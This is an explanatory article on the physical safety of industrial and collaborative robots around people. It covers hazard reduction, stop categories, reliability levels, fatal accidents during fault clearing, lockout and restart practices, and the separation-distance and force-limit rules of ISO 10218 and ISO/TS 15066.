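# Safety of robots and other AI-controlled machines around people: physical harm, stopping, handover and predictable movement

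## Hazards, safe states and ways of stopping a machine

Robot safety is the part of machine safety that protects people from injury near machines that sense their surroundings and move on their own. These machines include jointed arms that weld and pack in factories, wheeled carriers in warehouses, and two-legged robots meant for everyday life. Factories have traditionally used fences to keep robots and people apart. Where they share a room, people's safety depends on whether the machine can stop, whether people know who commands it and can tell what it is about to do, and what happens after something goes wrong.

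Much of the vocabulary comes from older machinery such as presses and saws, and law and technical standards define it precisely. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. Risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity. A heavy gripper hanging over a workbench is a hazard even when the building is empty, but the risk depends on how often people stand under it and how badly it would hurt them.

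### How machines injure people, and what designers do about it

A moving arm can strike a person, and a mobile robot can drive into one. A machine can also crush a limb by trapping it against something that does not give way, such as a post or another machine. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for inspectors at OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes less obvious hazards. A gripper can fail and drop its load, and a grinding wheel can break up and throw fragments. If a hydraulic line bursts, an arm can lose the pressure that holds it up and drop on whoever is below. Hot surfaces can burn people, blades can cut them, and a two-legged robot can fall on them. Small robots can also be dangerous, for example when a light arm holds a knife. OSHA warns that robots able to carry only 3 kg can be used in very dangerous applications.

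European law requires manufacturers to deal with hazards in a fixed order. They must first eliminate the hazard through design or, if that is not possible, make the risk as small as possible. They must then use guards and protective devices against the risks that design cannot remove. Finally, they must inform users about the remaining risks and any training or protective equipment they need.

The paper-cutting guillotine analysed by IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, shows why the order matters. The operator pushes a stack of paper under a knife by hand, a bar clamps the stack with great force, and the knife comes down. Designers cannot weaken the knife or the clamp without spoiling the cut, and they cannot keep hands out of the area because the operator has to line up the paper there. But they can link the two parts so that the clamping bar covers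 the knife whenever the knife rests at the top. This mechanical link alone prevents cuts from the stationary blade.

The moving blade needs protective devices. A two-hand control keeps the operator's hands away from the knife during a cut, and a light curtain, which detects anything crossing a plane of light beams, interrupts the cut if a second person reaches in. Instructions cover the remaining risks, but IFA accepts information as the main means of reducing a risk only in exceptional cases, where technical protection is not economically reasonable. OSHA likewise treats chains, flashing lights and horns as additions to other safeguards.

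Designers must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from the instructions but may result from predictable human behaviour. This can include defeating a safeguard. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that everybody will follow the manual.

### Normal, protective and emergency stops

When something is wrong, the control system should bring the machine to a safe state, a condition in which it should not hurt anyone. For most machines that means standing still, and they can stop in several ways.

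A normal stop ends or interrupts ordinary work. The Machinery Regulation requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, has a section on the normal stop. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, this stop should not release the load unintentionally, and one of its purposes is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Presumably some operators had been using the emergency stop for routine stops.

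A protective stop starts automatically when a safeguard detects a person or an open gate. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, to avert or limit harm. The button must stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must allow a restart without causing one. Otherwise, a worker who released it could set the machine moving towards a colleague still inside the guarded area.

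### Three ways for an arm to come to rest

The designer has to decide what the motors do when a person or a light curtain triggers a stop, for example while an arm is swinging a heavy crate across a workbench. Electrical standards for machinery sort the options into three stop categories.

In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts power to the motors immediately. Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, calls this an uncontrolled stop because the motors no longer help slow the arm. Only friction and mechanical brakes slow it, and the crate may leave its planned path before stopping. Joints that carry weight need additional brakes, as IFA points out for vertical axes, because gravity still pulls on them when the power is off. The Machinery Regulation also does not allow a held piece to fall when the power fails. A gripper held shut by a spring can meet this requirement, but a simple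 electromagnet drops the crate as soon as the current stops.

In a category 1 stop, the controller uses the motors to slow the arm and cuts their power once the arm is still, so a crate it is carrying can stay level and on its path. This depends on the controller working correctly during braking, so a safety-rated drive either monitors the deceleration or cuts the power after a set time, even if the arm is still moving.

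A category 2 stop slows the arm in the same way but leaves the power on, so the motors hold the crate in the air. OSHA says the practical advantages are a quicker return to work and less wear on the switching hardware. However, a fault could still move the arm, so a separate function monitors the standstill and any movement triggers an immediate stop. If the control system can confirm that nobody is still in the area, the robot may resume without anyone pressing a button.

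After any of the three stops, the arm stands still with the crate and looks much the same from across the room, but it still has power only after a category 2 stop. IFA lists only category 0 and category 1 responses for an emergency stop, because whoever presses the button should be left with a machine that has no power to move.

### Why the red button comes last

The Machinery Regulation calls emergency stop devices "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". An emergency stop works only if somebody sees the danger, understands it and reaches the button. OSHA gives 250 mm per second as the upper speed limit while a person programs a robot at close quarters. At that speed, an arm travels a quarter of a metre if someone hesitates for one second, and at full working speed it goes much further. The machine may also have already pinned the person in danger, making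 them the least able to reach the button.

IFA classes the emergency stop as a "complementary" measure, which should take effect when guards and protective devices have failed or someone has defeated them. Designers still have to build it to a high standard, because people will need it when other safeguards aren't working. On the guillotine, the emergency stop uses the same high-grade circuits as the other protective functions.

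Stopping a machine can also be the wrong response, or not enough on its own. If a guillotine halts with someone's hand under the clamp, the hand is still trapped, so springs drive the knife and the clamping bar back up. Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop may trigger protective movements where necessary, and it must not create additional risks. A machine does not need an emergency stop if having one would not lessen the risk.

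### From a detected person to a stopped motor

Automatic protection depends on safety functions, which are control system functions whose failure could immediately raise the risk of injury. One example is stopping a robot when a gate opens. A sensor detects that the gate has opened, a controller signals a stop, and a switch or drive removes power from the motor. If any of these steps fails, the person at the gate has no protection.

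Designers must therefore settle how reliable the whole chain has to be. Under ISO 13849-1, the most widely used standard for the purpose, they ask three questions about the hazard:

- Would the injury normally heal, or would it be permanent or fatal?
- Are people exposed often or for long periods? More than once every fifteen minutes counts as often.
- Could a person realistically get out of the way?

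The answers determine the required performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). The guillotine's safety functions need PL e because its moving knife can sever a limb, the operator reaches under it all day, and it falls too fast to dodge.

Each level corresponds to a band of probability that the chain will have a dangerous failure in any hour, meaning one that would stop the protection from working when someone needed it. A parallel family of standards uses safety integrity levels (SIL), each spanning a factor of ten. The bands below come from IFA, and the last column converts them into years of continuous running.

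| PL | Probability of dangerous failure per hour | Corresponding SIL | Average time to one dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | about 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | about 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | about 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

SIL 4 exists, but machinery standards do not use it. In its 2025 handbook on the current edition of ISO 13849-1, IFA describes the hourly figure as an average frequency instead of a probability, which may be easier to understand. A thousand machines running continuously at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the least reliable end of PL d, would have about nine dangerous failures a year in total. Most of those failures need not injure anyone, because a person also has to be in the way while the protection is not working.

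The dangerous failure rate of an emergency stop is the sum of the rates for detection, decision and reaction. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens example for conventional machinery. Detection contributes about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, decision 5.0, and reaction, which consists of two monitored power switches, 1.45. The total of roughly 7.4 per billion hours meets PL e. A calculation under the parallel standard gives 12.4 per billion hours for the same chain, which meets SIL 3. The grades are equivalent even though the totals differ, which suggests reading such figures as orders of magnitude.

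Because the rates add up, the result also depends on what the designer counts as part of the chain. IFA describes a guard door that stops five drives when it opens. Counting all five may push the total above the limit, although only two can hurt a person standing at that door. IFA recommends counting those two and treating the other three as ordinary stops. This is legitimate, but it depends on the designer correctly judging where people will stand and which movements can reach them.

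A low failure rate does not make up for a mistake in that judgement. Failure rates describe parts that break at random, whereas a design error is present in every copy of the machine from the first day. It can lie in the software, the specification or the choice of sensor. ISO 13849-1 therefore requires measures against such systematic faults before a chain qualifies for its level. IFA warns that favourable failure figures bring no benefit if the designers have overlooked something fundamental.

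### When power off is not enough

Most of this rests on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless. That keeps the last link in the chain simple, because if the safe state is "off", cutting the motor's power protects people even when the motor is faulty. A pair of power switches can do this with a reliability that engineers can calculate. The assumption has always had exceptions, such as a raised arm that needs a brake, but extra hardware could handle them. Three developments make the assumption harder to rely on.

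Some machines have to balance. A humanoid robot in mid-stride falls over if it loses power, so its safe state requires working motors and a working controller.

A light curtain reacts to anything that blocks its beams, and engineers can work out how often its parts will fail. But a camera whose software learned from examples to recognise people may miss someone in an unusual posture even when every component is working. If the system does not detect a person, it will not cut the power to protect them. Ding and colleagues describe a related problem with a learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid robot can still stop safely. They argue that the monitor may reduce the risk but does not by itself supply a failure rate that a certifier could use.

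The people around robots have also changed. OSHA's chapter is written for a workplace where even cleaners who pass inside the fence get some training about the robot. A visitor in a kitchen has had no such training and may not know where the stop button is, or that a motionless arm may still have live motors. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 that covers the robot itself, excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that key safety standards are not being adapted as fast as the technology is developing.

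Stopping is the main issue for workers who enter a robot's cell to clear a fault, for arms that work without a fence, and for humanoids that must stay upright or rely on learned detection to notice people. It is also the issue for a warehouse robot that learns from being interrupted, because the learning could change how it behaves when someone tries to stop it. The issue is command when a remote operator can take over a household robot, or when a language model turns someone's words into movement. For an arm reaching for one of two objects, the issue is anticipation, meaning whether a person nearby can tell early enough which one it will take. After a robot has struck a bystander, the issue is recovery, meaning what the robot does next.

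## Workers who enter a robot cell to clear a fault

Most factory robots work in a cell, a fenced area that nobody needs to enter while production runs smoothly. When a part jams or a sensor gets dirty, a worker has to go in. The fence no longer protects them, so their safety depends on the robot staying still until they come out.

### A storage rack at Ford, 1979

Robert Williams, aged 25, was the first US worker to die in a robot accident. He was killed at a Ford plant in Michigan on 25 January 1979. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes a storage system in which one-ton automated vehicles picked parts from shelves. The inventory system had a problem that day, so someone asked Williams to fetch parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of the rack, where a vehicle's arm crushed him from behind.

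The fault was in the inventory system, and the vehicles were still running when the worker climbed in. Posch's account mentions no gate or sensor that would have stopped them when he entered. According to Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, the robot continued working afterwards and half an hour passed before anyone found him.

### A sensor test, 2018

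On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a cell with three robots to adjust a sensor. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reproduces OSHA's summary of the incident. The worker asked the operator to restart the equipment to watch it run and confirm that the problem was gone. The equipment completed two cycles without incident. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's bay. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a frame that holds parts in position, and a probe on the jig pierced the worker's skull.

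The adjustment itself caused no harm. The robots were running on purpose, because the worker needed to watch them to test it. Cutting the power would therefore have protected the worker only during the adjustment. OSHA does not record where the worker stood for the first two cycles, or whether anything guarded the entrance to the bay. A working gate or scanner there should have stopped the robot as soon as the worker stepped in.

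A similar accident in Nebraska in December 2022 had a less serious outcome. RecallCheck, a website that republishes OSHA injury reports, describes a technician adjusting a spring on a welding carousel who asked the operator to turn the table so that the fault would show. As the table rotated, the leg of the robotic welder hit the technician's thigh.

### A closed door, 2019

On 5 February 2019, a worker looking for a fault in a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door. The robot arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines, according to the OSHA summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*.

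An interlocked door has a switch that stops the machine when the door opens and prevents it from running until the door closes. OSHA does not record why the worker shut the door, or who or what set the arm moving. The interlock may well have worked as designed. Its switch detects the position of the door, and a closed door usually means that everyone has come out. Here the worker was inside the cell, so closing the door removed the protection.

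### Going in through the gate

Workers who clear faults need protection when they enter the cell, while they work, during any test and when production restarts. The interlocked gate protects them on entry by triggering a protective stop, but only if they enter through the gate.

In Japan in 1981, a maintenance worker called Kenji Urada climbed over the fence around a robot. Posch reports that Urada then started the arm by accident and it crushed him. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues did not know this.

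A similar accident in 1984 killed a US die-cast operator with 15 years' experience. The rear end of a hydraulic robot pinned him against a post, according to the *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety. A safety rail with an interlocked gate enclosed two sides of the robot's working area. CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, concludes that he probably climbed over, under or around the rail. He had an air gun with him and may have been clearing scrap metal from the floor, a job another employee usually did with the robot on hold.

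Opening the gate also does not make it safe for a worker to stay in the cell for long. In an OSHA case study from a car-parts plant, reproduced in the trade magazine ISHN, opening the gates turned off the robots and rotating tables but left their energy sources connected. A robot could still hit a worker inside the cage if anything activated it.

### Isolating the energy and locking it off

Lockout prevents the machine from starting while a worker is inside the cell. The worker shuts the machine down, opens the switches and closes the valves that feed it, and puts a personal padlock on each. The worker then releases any energy still stored in springs, capacitors or pressurised cylinders, and tries to start the machine to check that it cannot move. The worker keeps the key while inside, so nobody else can restore the power. If several people go in, each adds a padlock, and the machine stays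 off until the last person has come out.

Regina Elsea, who was 20, died at the Ajin USA plant in Cusseta, Alabama, on 18 June 2016. According to Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016), the assembly line had stopped and she went into a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. OSHA found that Ajin had no procedures to prevent machinery from starting up during maintenance. According to OHS Insider, three co-workers had gone in with her, and Ajin and two staffing agencies faced penalties totaling more than $2.5 million.

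The line had already stopped when the four workers entered, but the robot still had an energy source and could receive a start command. Lockout would have removed the energy, whatever the command. It would also have helped in a case in OSHA's manual, in which a worker accidentally switched on the power to an assembly robot while a colleague was servicing it, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. In December 2017, at another Alabama plant, a robot came on while a worker was clearing slag from a welding tip. The worker's hip was broken and dislocated, according to RecallCheck's *Hwashin America Corporation*.

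### Working with the power on

Some jobs, such as teaching a robot new positions, can't be done with the power off. For these, OSHA recommends manual mode, which limits the robot to 250 mm per second and requires an enabling device.

This device is a three-position switch, often on the handheld control unit. The robot can move only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing the switch all the way in stops the robot. The third position is there because people who are startled or in pain may clench their hand instead of opening it, and with a two-position switch a clenched hand would keep the robot moving.

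The low speed gives the worker time to react, and the enabling device keeps control with the person in danger. In the 2018 case, by contrast, the operator had started the robots, but it was the worker who was within their reach.

Holding a robot's controls does not by itself keep a worker safe. In 1994 a worker at a wheel manufacturer was inside a machining unit, adjusting it for a different wheel size, with the robot's controls in his hands. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* records that he apparently activated the robot as he bent over a wheel to check the settings. The robot came in to collect the wheel and crushed him against it. OSHA does not describe the controls, so it is unclear whether they had an enabling device. A three-position device would have made an accidental start less likely, because the robot can move only while the worker keeps a steady, deliberate grip on it.

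An enabling device protects the person holding it, so anyone else in the cell needs one too. OSHA also notes that the device stops other equipment in the cell, such as a conveyor, only if the designer has connected that equipment to it.

Manual mode cannot reproduce a fault that appears only at full speed. For a test like the one in 2018, the worker has to watch from outside the fence, through a window or by camera if necessary. NIOSH recommends building in remote diagnostic instruments so that people can do as much troubleshooting as possible from outside the robot's reach.

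### Resetting and restarting

After the worker comes out and closes the gate, the robot should stay still until somebody presses a reset button to confirm that the cell is empty and then gives a separate start command. The button should be outside the fence, out of reach from inside, and have a view of the whole cell from where it is pressed.

On 2 December 2024, an 18-year-old worker went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and sensors at the entrance stopped the robot as he walked in. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* reports that a co-worker, not knowing he was still inside, then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him. The entrance sensors had detected him going in but could not show whether he had left, so the decision to restart depended on the co-worker's belief about whether anyone was inside.

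If the person at the reset button cannot see the whole cell, designers can fit a scanner or a pressure-sensitive mat that blocks a restart while someone is inside. They can also put a second button at the back of the cell, which a worker must press on the way out before the reset button outside will work. Lockout would have protected the 18-year-old without these devices, because his own padlock would have kept the power off.

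Clearing a fault can restart a robot without anyone pressing a button. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was waiting in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent the signal the program had been waiting for, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker.

Similar accidents can happen outside a robot cell. In 2015 a laser-guided forklift killed a worker in a bottled-water warehouse in Washington State. Torn plastic from the pallet wrapping often blocked these forklifts' sensors, according to the Washington State FACE Program's *Automation/Robot Fatality Narrative* (2018). Layne reports that the worker was trying to remove a piece of debris when the forklift reactivated.

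OSHA allows servicing in automatic mode only if safeguards keep the robot from operating, or stop it and prevent a restart. A signal from a production sensor cannot justify an automatic restart, because it shows only that a part is in place or a light beam is clear, not that the area is empty. The worker who has just repositioned the part or cleared the beam is probably still inside it.

### Counts of deaths and injuries

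Layne searched the descriptions in the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017, 34 of them involving stationary robots. In 24 of the 41 cases (59%), the description mentioned maintenance on the robot. Seventeen of these gave the type of work, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault.

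Layne treats these as minimum figures because the search may have missed deaths that the census described in other words, and short descriptions may have left out maintenance. The share of descriptions that mentioned maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but the descriptions also became more detailed, so the rise may only reflect better records.

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents, most of them nonfatal, in the severe injury reports that US employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of these, and the typical injuries were finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. These reports omit many injuries. According to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026), they cover only injuries that lead to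 a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye, and about half of US workers come under federal enforcement.

The largest set of US cases comes from insurance claims, which include minor injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims after three reviewers checked each of 2,399 keyword matches. In 85% of these claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work. A fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and 19% involved a robot with no power, so lockout would not have prevented them.

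Annual claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Fewer claims could also mean that fewer people insured by the state worked near robots. The claims also don't show how well fences work. Only 14% clearly involved a caged robot, but in 55% the description left this unclear.

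### Whether clearing a fault is more dangerous than normal running

In *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, Patrick Davison, director of standards development at the US Robotic Industries Association, calls serious injuries during production "very unlikely" and says they usually occur during installation, maintenance and troubleshooting.

Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, classified 369 Korean accidents from 2009 to 2019 and placed 46% of them in operation, 43% in maintenance and 11% in installation or preparation. They report that the accidents in operation happened during abnormal jobs, typically removing debris without stopping the robot properly or checking whether products were in good order. Layne might have counted many of these jobs as maintenance. The boundary between the two categories is too loose to compare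 the studies' percentages directly, but both studies show people getting hurt when they step in to fix a problem.

The risk of an activity depends on how much time it takes up as well as on its share of accidents. If robots spent 5% of their time under maintenance and 95% running normally, Layne's 24 maintenance deaths would have occurred in a twentieth of the time, and the death rate per hour would be about 27 times the rate for the other 17 deaths. If maintenance took 20% of the time, the ratio would be between five and six. The rates would be equal only if maintenance took about 59% of the time, and a factory with that much downtime would be very unproductive. None of these studies measured the real share, but maintenance would have the higher death rate per hour at any plausible value.

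This calculation uses the robot's hours, and using the hours people spend within its reach could give a very different result. A fenced cell should be empty during normal running, so people spend few hours there, but anyone inside faces a robot at full speed. An hour beside a running robot is almost certainly more dangerous than an hour beside one that is locked off. Fault clearing probably causes so many of the deaths because it is the main reason people go inside.

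These studies cannot show how much lockout reduces the risk, because nobody recorded how often workers entered cells and came out unhurt, with or without it. The case for lockout rests on how it works, and it is a strong case because a robot with no energy cannot swing its arm into anyone.

Robots take over dangerous work, and counts of robot accidents leave out the injuries this prevents. These accidents therefore do not show that robots make factories more dangerous overall. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes an analysis of US workplaces from 2005 to 2011 in which an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers, or roughly nine fewer injuries per robot each year. That seems a lot for one machine, and plants with many robots may differ from others in ways that also affect safety.

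### Why workers go in without locking off

A stopped robot cell often holds up the whole line. If clearing a jam takes 30 seconds and a full lockout adds five minutes, ten jams in a shift stop the cell for five minutes without lockout and 55 minutes with it. OSHA lists time pressure, from employers and sometimes from workers themselves, as a source of accidents, because people in a hurry skip shutdown steps and fail to notice where their colleagues are.

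Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents to unsafe behaviour, and in 148 of those the worker had entered a dangerous place. They link this to heavy workloads, haste and tight delivery deadlines. Because they studied only accidents, their data cannot show how many workers under the same deadlines locked off the machine properly. Still, the findings suggest that telling workers to be careful will achieve little if production targets leave them no time for it.

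OSHA says the most common problem is that workers become so familiar with a robot that they put themselves in a hazardous position. A worker who has cleared the same jam hundreds of times without harm has some reason to think the task is safe, but the robot may have stayed still each time only because no start signal arrived.

New workers, by contrast, may not realise that a stopped robot can move again when it receives a signal. In Ohio, 98 of the claims came from temporary-agency workers in manufacturing, and Suresh and colleagues note that such workers often lack safety training and do not know the workplace.

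The most reliable way to deal with time pressure is to give people fewer reasons to enter the cell. If workers can clean a sensor from outside the fence, the job takes less time than a lockout and keeps them out of the robot's reach.

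## Robot arms that work beside people without a fence

At a shared workbench, a worker might push a cable into a housing while a robot arm takes the next housing from a tray 40 cm away. The worker is within the arm's reach all day and no fence separates them, so the arm has to be safe while it is moving.

Designers can make the arm stop before anyone reaches it, or move gently enough that a collision does no harm. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set out rules for both approaches. In February 2025 these rules became part of ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot installations.

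### What the 2025 revision changed

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that ISO moved the contact limits into an annex without changing them. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the formulas for keeping distance are now in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow them. The method for measuring contact forces is in an informative annex, which only gives guidance.

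The revision also restricted the term "collaborative" to whole applications, meaning the arm together with its gripper, workpiece and task. An arm that may qualify when it hands over sponges does not qualify when it holds a chisel. Manufacturers sell light, rounded arms as collaborative robots, or cobots, and Zanella and colleagues warn that people may believe such arms are safe by design.

The previous edition required the same reliability level, PL d, for all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions, the new edition gives each function its own default level, which a designer may change after a more thorough risk assessment. The protective stop stays at PL d, but the emergency stop needs only PL c, which fits its role as a backup. Class I robots, which are too weak to pose a significant hazard, usually need only PL b. ANSI, the US standards body, lists new cybersecurity requirements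 among the changes, as well as a test for the maximum force of Class I robots.

On 7 September 2026 the European Commission listed both parts of ISO 10218 in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows these standards can now presume that its robot meets the requirements they cover in the Machinery Directive, the predecessor of the Machinery Regulation.

### Stopping before a hand arrives

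Suppose a light curtain stands between the worker and the arm. It has to be far enough away that a hand passing through the beams cannot reach the arm before the arm stops. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, long used this formula for the minimum distance S:

S = K × T + C

- K is the speed at which the person approaches. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives 2 metres per second for a reaching hand and 1.6 for someone walking.
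- T is the time from the moment the sensor reacts until the machine is still. Engineers who measure it take the longest of ten measurements.
- C allows for how far a hand can get through the beams before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects at least d millimetres thick, Ding and colleagues give C as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres.

If the curtain and controller need 0.1 seconds and the arm needs another 0.2 to stop, the total stopping time T is 0.3 seconds. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm thick, the added distance C is 0.128 m. At an approach speed of 2 metres per second, the required distance is 0.6 + 0.128 = 0.728 m. Because this is more than half a metre, the standard lets designers recalculate with 1.6 metres per second, as long as the new distance is at least half a metre. The curtain must then be at least 0.48 + 0.128 = 0.608 m from the nearest point the arm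 can reach.

The 2024 edition replaces C with the largest of several allowances for reaching past the safeguard. It also adds a term, Z, for effects such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

### Keeping distance from a moving arm

A fixed curtain stops the arm whenever somebody reaches through, even if the arm is at the far end of the bench. With speed and separation monitoring, a scanner or camera follows the person instead, and the arm slows or stops only when the gap becomes too small. The required gap then has to include the arm's own movement:

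S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the arm stops. S_r is how far the arm moves before it starts braking, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for how far a person can reach in before being detected. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small bench arm that moves at 0.3 metres per second, reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15 seconds. The researchers assumed that people would approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. The table adds up the terms for that approach speed and for ordinary walking speed, assuming steady braking.

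| Term | Person at 0.8 m/s | Person at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel over 0.23 s (S_h) | 0.184 m | 0.368 m |
| Arm's travel while reacting (S_r) | 0.024 m | 0.024 m |
| Arm's braking distance (S_s) | 0.022 m | 0.022 m |
| Reaching in undetected (C) | 0.080 m | 0.080 m |
| Position errors (Z_d + Z_r) | 0.040 m | 0.040 m |
| Required gap | 0.350 m | 0.534 m |

The person's movement makes up more than half of the gap in both cases, so the assumed approach speed affects the gap more than any property of this arm does. Even someone standing still at a bench can move a hand faster than 0.8 metres per second.

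The required gap can also grow during the robot's working life. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), it rises from about 1.90 m to about 2.86 m when the reaction time increases by 60 milliseconds, the brakes weaken and the position error grows by 10 cm. Weaker brakes account for 0.70 m of the increase, because the robot travels further before stopping and the person has more time to approach. A gap of 2 m, which was enough at first, is then 86 cm too short.

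The current distance is also not enough to judge safety, because the person and arm may keep moving toward each other while the arm brakes. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a controller that predicts the smallest gap during braking. All these calculations assume that the robot can brake to a stop at any moment, which a humanoid in mid-stride cannot do.

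Keeping distance works well for a large arm that people approach occasionally. At the shared bench, the worker's hands are 40 cm from the tray, so the small arm would hardly ever move if the walking-speed figure were applied. For such work, designers usually accept that contact will happen and limit how hard it can be.

### Bumps and clamps

This second approach is called power and force limiting. The rules distinguish two types of contact. In transient contact, the arm bumps into a body part that can move away, such as a hand in mid-air. In quasi-static contact, the arm clamps the body part against something, such as a bench, and keeps pressing.

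The force and pressure limits differ by body region. The limits below come from DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers. According to the guide, ISO/TS 15066 adopted the same limits. The last column gives the stiffness of the spring that represents each region in collision tests.

| Body region | Clamping force | Impact force | Clamping pressure | Stiffness |
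|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 40 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 25 N/mm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² | 10 N/mm |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² | 50 N/mm |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | no increase | 110–130 N/cm² | 150 N/mm |
| Face | 65 N | no increase | 110 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |

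Except on the head, the force and pressure limits for a brief impact are twice those for clamping. Clamping can begin with an impact, so *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) limits the force on a hand to 280 N for the first half second and to 140 N, roughly the weight of a 14 kg object, after that.

The robot must meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. If it presses on the breastbone with 140 N over one square centimetre, the force is just acceptable, but the pressure exceeds the limit of 120 N/cm² for that spot. A broad, padded surface solves the pressure problem, but the force limit still applies because even a padded push can overload deeper tissue or knock someone over.

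A robot arm can trap a person even when the clamping is permitted, so DGUV requires a way for them to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

An arm's controller can limit its speed before a collision, but the force depends on what the arm hits. The standard therefore converts between speed and force with a simple model, which Zanella and colleagues derive step by step. In the model, a robot of mass m_R moves at speed v towards a body part of mass m_H that is at rest, and the tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness k.

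1. The spring is at its shortest when the robot and the body part move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed as m_R × v / (m_R + m_H).
2. By then, the moving masses have lost kinetic energy equal to ½ × μ × v². Here μ is the reduced mass, m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H), which is always smaller than either of the two masses.
3. The spring has stored this energy. A spring pressing with force F holds F² / 2k.
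4. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives v = F / √(μk).

If F is the force limit, v is the highest permitted speed. This speed is the same whether or not the body part bounces off afterwards, because the force has already peaked by then.

ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's mass in a collision as the load plus half the mass of its moving parts. For an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load, including the gripper, this gives 10 kg. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, quote the specification's effective masses as 0.6 kg for a hand and 40 kg for the back, and they quote the same hand stiffness as DGUV. The table also uses 40 kg for the chest.

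| Contact | Reduced mass μ | Stiffness k | Force limit F | Permitted speed v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 0.57 kg | 75,000 N/m | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 8.0 kg | 25,000 N/m | 280 N | 0.63 m/s |
| Hand against the bench | 10 kg | 75,000 N/m | 280 N | 0.32 m/s |
| Chest against a wall | 10 kg | 25,000 N/m | 280 N | 0.56 m/s |

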